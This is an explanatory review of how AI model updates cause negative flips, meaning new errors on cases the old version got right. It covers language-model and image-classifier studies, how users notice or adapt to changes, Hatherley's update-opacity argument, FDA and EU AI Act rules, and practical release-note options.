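*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looks for negative flips in six updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It treats the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger. The table covers the other five updates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. "Lost" is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong, or 1 minus the compatibility score.

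| Update | MMLU-Pro, change in accuracy | Lost | GSM8K, change in accuracy | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

Even Gemma, which improved greatly on the exam, got wrong a quarter of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The exam losses are probably less serious for an operator than they look, because the old models tended to be less confident about the right answers that later became wrong, and some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses that nobody should have relied on. Losses were mostly much smaller on the math problems, which require a worked-out answer.

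Sheng and Lu tested whether anything measurable when a model answers could reveal a negative flip. On the exam, the best signal was low confidence in the new model. When the old answer was known to be right, this signal had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85. Without that knowledge, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong. On harder math and on programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models assigned to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

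A developer could use such a signal to send risky questions back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of cases in three combinations of update and task. With signals that compare the two models, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The best result was about three more solved problems out of 164, and they chose the signals after seeing how they performed. The old model repairs some negative flips, but it also gets wrong some questions that the new model would have answered correctly.

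### Newer models and tested instructions

The models in that study date from 2023 to 2025. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested more recent ones on a task where an operator often puts considerable effort into writing the model's instructions, or prompt. The models graded from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a web search, and a grade counted as right if it matched a human's. Yu and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model.

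| Update | Right judgments | Negative flips, share of all judgments | Share of old right judgments lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 58% → 37% | 28.0% | 48% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 23% → 38% | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 → 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% → 58% | 5.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.7 → 3.8 Flash | 48% → 49% | 2.3% | 5% |

The percentages of correct judgments are averages over two sets of searches, and the last column is derived from the other figures. The 28.0% must be a share of all judgments, although the paper describes it as a share of the old model's correct judgments. Accuracy fell by 21 points, which is already 36% of the old model's correct judgments, so the share of them lost can't be only 28.0% and is actually almost half.

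The effect also depended on the prompt. With a second prompt, which had the model grade a passage against a list of questions, the same change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy on both sets of searches. So an operator can't tell from a model's general test scores whether an update will help with a particular prompt, and has to test the prompt again.

Some of the new errors followed a pattern, which should make them easier to learn. In the Gemini Flash family, 31% of the negative flips under the first prompt happened because the newer model gave too much weight to a single keyword, condition or side topic. Under the second prompt, 33% happened because it graded marginally relevant passages as irrelevant. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under test, sorted the errors into these categories, but the researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found them consistent with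 human judgment.

### Recent ways to reduce negative flips

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories. More categories leave less room between them, so a small shift can push a picture of a cat into a neighboring new category. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every new category, so the model has to learn the old categories well enough for them to outscore the new ones despite the bonus. The bonus is removed after training, which leaves the old categories with a wider margin.

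On its own, this would make the model worse at the new categories. The researchers therefore trained it to copy only the correct predictions of the old model and of a new one trained separately on all the categories. This leaves out both models' mistakes but may still pass on poor confidence scores, the weakness Bansal and colleagues had found in this kind of copying.

On CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures, ordinary retraining raised the error rate on the old categories from 33% to 40%, and 14% of the test pictures in those categories were negative flips. The new method lowered these figures to 34% and 9%. It also slightly reduced the error rate on all categories, from 39.1% to 38.6%. Accuracy and compatibility conflicted little here, probably because ordinary retraining had damaged performance on the old categories so much that protecting it improved both. On the larger ImageNet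 collection, the new method reduced negative flips from 9.2% to 6.1%.

For language models, a common approach is replay, which mixes old material into the new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying data from a model's first stage of training greatly reduces forgetting, though some remains because the model's capacity is limited. Developers who don't have the original data can have the old model write questions and answers, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) does with small Qwen models. That paper also measures the share of right answers that survive, which is the same measure as the compatibility score, and finds that good averages can hide losses. The old model's answers may include mistakes, which replay could pass on.

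Another method avoids retraining by blending the weights of the old and new models. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites 2024 work by Schumann and colleagues in which this reduces negative flips while keeping some of the new model's gains. *RAGFlip* itself studies systems that search for documents before they answer. Replacing the search component can also cause negative flips, so an operator may see new errors even though the language model hasn't changed.

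Teaching a model to say "I don't know" is also an update, and it can make the model stop giving some right answers it used to give. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds only an option to abstain. It uses a separate set of pictures to set the threshold for abstaining, based on how many right answers would be lost.

### Whether users catch up

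An obvious objection to this effort is that people adapt. The players in the third group leveled off again, and someone who has learned the new boundary earns 3.4 cents per object instead of 3.2. On this view, compatibility matters only until people have adapted, but the gain from accuracy is permanent.

Whether that holds depends on how long people have before the next update. Suppose that relearning takes *R* cases, during which the user earns *l* less per case than before the update. Afterwards, she earns *g* more. The update pays for itself before the next one only if the number of cases between updates, *T*, satisfies

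$$g\,(T-R) > l\,R, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T > R\left(1+\frac{l}{g}\right)$$

So the interval has to be longer than the relearning time, and often much longer. With the game's payoffs, and when all the errors have moved, *l* is 3 cents and *g* is 0.2 cents, so the interval must be 16 times the relearning time.

Larger improvements change the balance. The next table again starts with a player who knows the boundary of an 80% version. It assumes that all the new errors fall elsewhere and that she needs five mistakes to learn the new boundary, as one player did with the small circles.

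| New accuracy | Earnings before relearning | Earnings after relearning | Objects until the fifth mistake | Objects until the update has paid for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.2¢ | 3.4¢ | 33 | 533 |
| 90% | 1.2¢ | 3.6¢ | 50 | 300 |
| 95% | 2.2¢ | 3.8¢ | 100 | 267 |
| 99% | 3.0¢ | 3.96¢ | 500 | 632 |

The five mistakes cost 100 cents in every row, and a larger improvement recovers that loss faster. But operators take longer to learn from rare errors, so the last row has the longest wait.

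At 99%, however, the player doesn't need to learn the new boundary. She can ignore the old one, accept every answer and earn 3.8 cents per object from the start. Accepting everything beats her old 3.2 cents whenever the new version is right more than 96% of the time. The objection is therefore strongest for very large improvements, provided that users realize how much better the machine has become, and weakest for modest ones like the update in the experiment. Only 75 objects remained in that game after the update, too few to show whether the third group would eventually have come out ahead.

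Some developers now release models quickly enough for this to matter. According to Yu and colleagues, Google released Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 within three and a half months in 2026, or about one every five weeks. Someone who handles 20 cases each working day handles 500 in five weeks. According to the table, 500 cases are enough for an update to 90% or 95% but not for one to 85%. In the grading task, at least, these Gemini updates shifted errors much less than the table assumes. The last update got wrong only about 5% of the judgments that the previous version had got right.

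The table also assumes that the user finds out about each mistake immediately. A doctor who waits 30 days to learn whether a patient returned to the hospital would have complete results for only the first few days' patients before the next version arrived. A developer with a small improvement may do better to release it together with the next one, so that users like her have to relearn the machine's errors once instead of twice.

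## What users notice and are told when a model changes

People start relearning a machine's errors only when they suspect the machine has changed, and developers often replace a model with little or no announcement. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice such a change without being told. The study used a tool for identifying people in photographs from the American Civil War. A user submits a portrait, a face-recognition model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user decides whether any show the same person.

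### An unannounced switch

The researchers compared two Microsoft models, which performed very differently on these portraits.

| | 2017 model | 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of results | 378 | 20 |
| Share of correct matches retrieved | 54% | 76% |
| Ranking of correct matches (average precision, 1 is perfect) | 0.41 | 0.79 |

In an online experiment, 252 people each did eight searches. For each search, the software picked one of the models at random without telling them. Participants rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100 and, from the second search on, judged whether it was the same model as in the previous search. The screen showed the number of results and the waiting time for both searches.

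The 1,764 answers were right 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. People reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. Mohanty and colleagues describe people as better at spotting a change than at recognizing that nothing had changed. But people reported a change more often when there was none, so the answers mostly reflect an inclination to say "different".

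To decide whether the model had changed, people relied on how accurate each model seemed. The paper contradicts itself on whether a bigger gap in perceived accuracy made them more or less likely to report a change, but only "more likely" fits its conclusions. The number of results had no significant effect on people's answers, although it should have revealed the switch. Nearly every search used a new portrait, so participants could easily have thought that a long list was due to the portrait. The waiting time, which the researchers sometimes stretched to 12 seconds, also had no significant effect.

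Perceived accuracy was a real but weak clue. The new model's average rating was 34, and the old one's was 18. Judging by the reported test statistic, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points, so a randomly chosen search with the new model would be rated higher than one with the old model only about 58% of the time. That difference is hard to notice in eight searches, even though it is clear across 2,016.

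People found 63% of the correct matches in their results with the new model and 56% with the old one. With either model, about 81% of the matches they reported were correct. When the results contained no correct match, their false positive rate was 28% with the new model and 25% with the old one, not a significant difference. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model barely improved performance.

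That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the 63% and 56% leave out matches that the model never retrieved. Multiplying each figure by the share of matches the model retrieved suggests that people would find about 48% of all correct matches with the new model (0.76 × 0.63) and 30% with the old one (0.54 × 0.56). The estimate is rough because the averages come from different sets of searches, but it suggests that people benefited considerably from an update they couldn't detect.

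With the new model, users also scrolled through about 12 fewer results, spent 17 seconds less per search, and had 46% higher odds of accepting a face as a match. Merely believing that the model had changed made almost no difference, except that they scrolled through about two more results.

In one respect, a change was harder to notice in the experiment than it would be in real work. The participants had no time to get used to either model, while someone who has used one version for a year knows what its results normally look like before the single switch. But few real updates cut the number of results from 378 to 20, so many would give a regular user less to notice.

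### Ten regular users and their theories

The tool in the experiment imitated a real website, Civil War Photo Sleuth, which used the 2017 model. In April 2023 the site added the 2021 model and a button for switching between them. Ten regular users then each investigated ten photographs over two weeks and kept a diary. They knew which model was "old" and which was "new", but nobody had told them how the models differed.

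Users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. Some liked the shorter lists, while others enjoyed digging through the long ones. They also formed theories about how the models worked, and many of these theories conflicted. One user thought the new model focused on facial hair, another on the eyes and nose, and a third thought hairstyle came first. Two users found the old model slower, although the models took equally long. One of the two explained that the old model produced far more results.

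A wrong theory of how a model works can lead to a wrong identification. One user decided that the new model also read words tagged on the photographs. Someone who believes this might think a match confirms the name written on a portrait, even though the model has only compared faces.

The button did let users catch errors. One user found that a face the old model ranked second was missing from the new model's results, which is a negative flip. A user with only the new model would have had no sign that it was missing. Another user found a match that appeared only in the new model's results.

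### When people know about an update

Knowing about an update doesn't guarantee that people judge it well. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) told participants that an AI had changed. Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with 15 cases before the update and 15 after. For each case, the AI gave a recommendation and explained it by highlighting the two features that influenced it most. After the update, everyone doing the same task got the same recommendations, but the explanations stayed the same for some participants, changed partly for others, and changed almost completely for the rest.

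People noticed the changed explanations mainly if they had learned the old ones, and fewer than 30% had learned all three patterns they were tested on. The changes had no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI's advice. In the loan task, however, trust and satisfaction rose when the AI switched from features such as the month of the loan to income and credit score, and fell when it switched the other way.

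The more the explanations seemed to have changed, the more accurate participants believed the new model was. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect every update to be an improvement and take a big change as a sign of a big improvement. Participants received no feedback on accuracy, so they had little else to judge it by.

People may also change how they use a system when they know it is new. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the logs of a public chat site that offered GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4. They analyzed how people phrased their requests separately from what they asked for. Users generally settled on a few habitual phrasings within three to five sessions. For 246 people who tried both models, each person's last few GPT-3.5 requests were phrased almost identically. Their first GPT-4 requests differed from those about as much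 as a beginner's first requests differ from each other.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the new model set off a new round of exploration. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because it measures how far the new requests are from the old ones, not how varied the new ones are. A user who switched from always writing "Please help me write" to always writing "Write" would show a big change without exploring at all. The users in the study had also chosen to try GPT-4, so they may have been unusually curious.

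### Hatherley's argument about update opacity

Users who know that a model has changed may still not know how or why its behavior is different. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity. By his strict definition, it exists when even experts can't say why the current version gives one answer to an input and the previous version gave another. His argument has six premises:

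1. The world changes and models lose accuracy, so developers have to update them.
2. Even a small update can change the answer to an identical input.
3. The new answer isn't always better than the old one.
4. Operators rely on mental models they formed with the earlier version.
5. To judge a changed answer and adjust quickly, operators need to understand why it changed.
6. An explanation of the current version doesn't give them that understanding.

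He concludes that updates create a problem of their own, which the usual methods for explaining AI don't solve.

The first four premises are well supported. Hospitals have seen their mix of patients change, and updated models do get some cases wrong that earlier versions got right. The fifth is more doubtful, because an operator may only need to know where the answers have changed and which version is right more often in those cases. Hatherley objects to relying on accuracy alone, because a comparison can come out differently for a whole population, a local community or patients with one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these groupings. This is a serious difficulty when comparing doctors with machines, which is the case he discusses. It matters less for two versions of a model, because a developer can run both on the same past cases and report the results for each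 group.

His main example is a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses from the model. Few doctors would see two such similar patients and remember the first. Mohanty's experiment suggests that a more common problem may be that users notice no conflict and keep their old habits.

Hatherley also considers the objection that human experts change their minds without explaining themselves. He agrees that this can cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent, unexplained changes to advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But a colleague can answer questions about a change, and a single model can influence far more decisions than any one person.

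### Whether explaining each version is enough

We can test the sixth premise on the machine that sorts letters from parcels by thickness. Suppose an update moves its dividing line from 3 cm to 3.5 cm. The old version gave an item 3.2 cm thick a 60% probability of being a parcel, while the new one gives it 35% and classifies it as a letter. Both versions list thickness as the most important feature, so the explanation stays the same although the answer has changed. In Wang and Yin's experiments, by contrast, people saw new explanations without any change in the recommendations that would account for them. Comparing explanations of this kind can therefore lead people to miss a changed answer or to infer a change that didn't happen.

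A complete description of both versions would be enough to show what changed. Anyone with the two formulas for the mail-sorting model can work out that only items between 3 and 3.5 cm have changed category. But most modern models are far too large to read this way, which is one reason Hatherley favors simpler, interpretable models for high-stakes decisions until something better exists. Even with a simple model, telling a postal worker "items between 3 and 3.5 cm now count as letters" is more useful than giving them both formulas.

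Researchers have proposed ways to produce such an account for larger models. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) presents a way to find the cases where the explanation has changed most, but leaves it to later research to establish whether people find them useful. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes a "transition report" for each update. In its case study, a measure of the model's behavior fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after an update. The researchers traced the drop to one layer of the network, and an intervention there raised the measure to 22.6%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. They wrote the report for release committees, incident investigators and auditors. An operator would need to know which cases to check, and the name of a layer doesn't help with that.

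Hatherley warns that explanations of how two versions of a model differ would be approximations, so they could make people too confident in a wrong answer. They would also give busy people more to read.

Examples may work better than explanations. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people train a computer character to collect colored balls on a grid and avoid lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected its moves, and the system picked a new version that best matched their corrections. One group only read that the character had been updated. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side on either the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

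People who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at judging whether the update had helped, especially when it had made things worse. The demonstrations counteracted people's tendency to assume that their own feedback had helped. But showing only the largest difference can also mislead. If a new version gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the eighteenth, it is 7 points better overall, but users would see only the loss. They would need to see a few typical cases as well.

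### What US medical device makers may change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for some updates in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their expected effects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

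The manufacturer has to follow its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) exactly. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a change needs a new submission if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria. The FDA's guidance on these plans isn't binding. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the guidance's two editions to December 4, 2024, and August 18, 2025.

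Clinicians learn about the changes through the device's labeling, which includes its instructions for use. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), under the first edition of the guidance the labeling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, so that users know its performance, inputs or use may change. After each update, the manufacturer should add to the labeling what it changed, how it made the changes and how it will inform users.

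A device can meet all these conditions and still surprise a clinician. Suppose a plan allows a sepsis model to be retrained as long as it catches at least 80% of cases in a test with 400 sepsis patients. The old version catches 328 of them (82%) and the new one catches 340 (85%), so the update passes. But if only 300 patients are caught by both versions, the new one misses 28 that the old one caught. New labeling that gives only the 85% doesn't help a doctor find patients like those 28.

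A manufacturer could limit such losses by including a minimum compatibility score in its plan. But Hatherley points out that sepsis has no universally accepted definition or test, so the number of lost cases depends on the definition used.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has similar rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to give instructions to the organization that uses the system. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limitations, human oversight measures, maintenance such as software updates, and any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment (the check before a system goes on the market).

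Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice unexpected performance, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. An operator whose understanding is based on last year's version would struggle with the first two. Neither article explicitly requires a list of cases where a new version does worse than the old one, but a regulator could reasonably argue that operators can't oversee a changed system without being told about its new weaknesses.

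These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028.

Users may also need to hear about changes outside the model. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends Hatherley's idea to any system update that affects how people can rely on the model, including a redesigned interface or a new oversight procedure. For example, if a hospital raises its threshold for sepsis alerts, the lack of an alert becomes less reassuring, even though the model is the same.

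### Release notes, version choice and practice

Microsoft advises designers to tell users when an AI system adds or updates capabilities, and to limit disruptive changes. Mohanty and colleagues point out that such guidelines give little indication of what to tell people. The table compares the practical options.

| Measure | What it gives the user | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Bare notice of an update | A reason to pay attention | Less helpful than well-chosen examples in the grid game |
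| Before-and-after examples | A view of what has changed | Better judgments of updates in the grid game |
| Written summary of new limits and accuracy | Facts to check against experience | None in these studies |
| Choice between versions | A way to compare answers | Diaries of ten users, without a measure of accuracy |
| Fixed version with a retirement date | Time to test the replacement | None in these studies |
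| Practice with the new version | Direct experience of its errors | None in these studies |

A useful release note for the photograph tool might read: "You will now see about 20 results instead of several hundred. The new model finds more correct matches but misses some that the old one found, so try both if a search fails." The note could include two example searches, one that the new model gets right and one that it gets wrong. Hatherley proposes more detailed "update cards" that cover, for example, changes in the error boundary, but notes that they become impractical if a system changes every other day.

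OpenAI's experience in August 2025 shows that an announcement may not be enough. When it launched GPT-5, it abruptly withdrew the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues describe a backlash from people whose usual prompts no longer worked as well and from others who felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about model releases, recommends keeping established models available during a transition where possible. People who post on Reddit may have stronger opinions than most users, but the advice is consistent with how the ten diary keepers used their button.

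A fixed version stays the same until a date that the developer announces in advance, so what an operator knows about it remains true and the operator has time to test its replacement. The test has to be fairly large. If the new version fails on a kind of case that makes up 1% of the work, a random sample of 100 past cases has a 37% chance of including no cases of that kind. With 300 cases, the chance falls to 5%.

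Fixed versions also make it easy to put off a good update. Civil War Photo Sleuth didn't add Microsoft's 2021 model until April 2023. A hospital model that stays fixed for too long can lose accuracy as the patient population changes.

The quickest way to retrain operators would be to concentrate on what has changed. A developer could run the old and new versions on 1,000 past cases with known outcomes and pick out the cases where their answers differ. If they differ in 5% of cases, operators would have 50 to practice on, with feedback after each one. Operators would also need some cases where both versions agree, or they might stop relying on the new version where it works as well as before.
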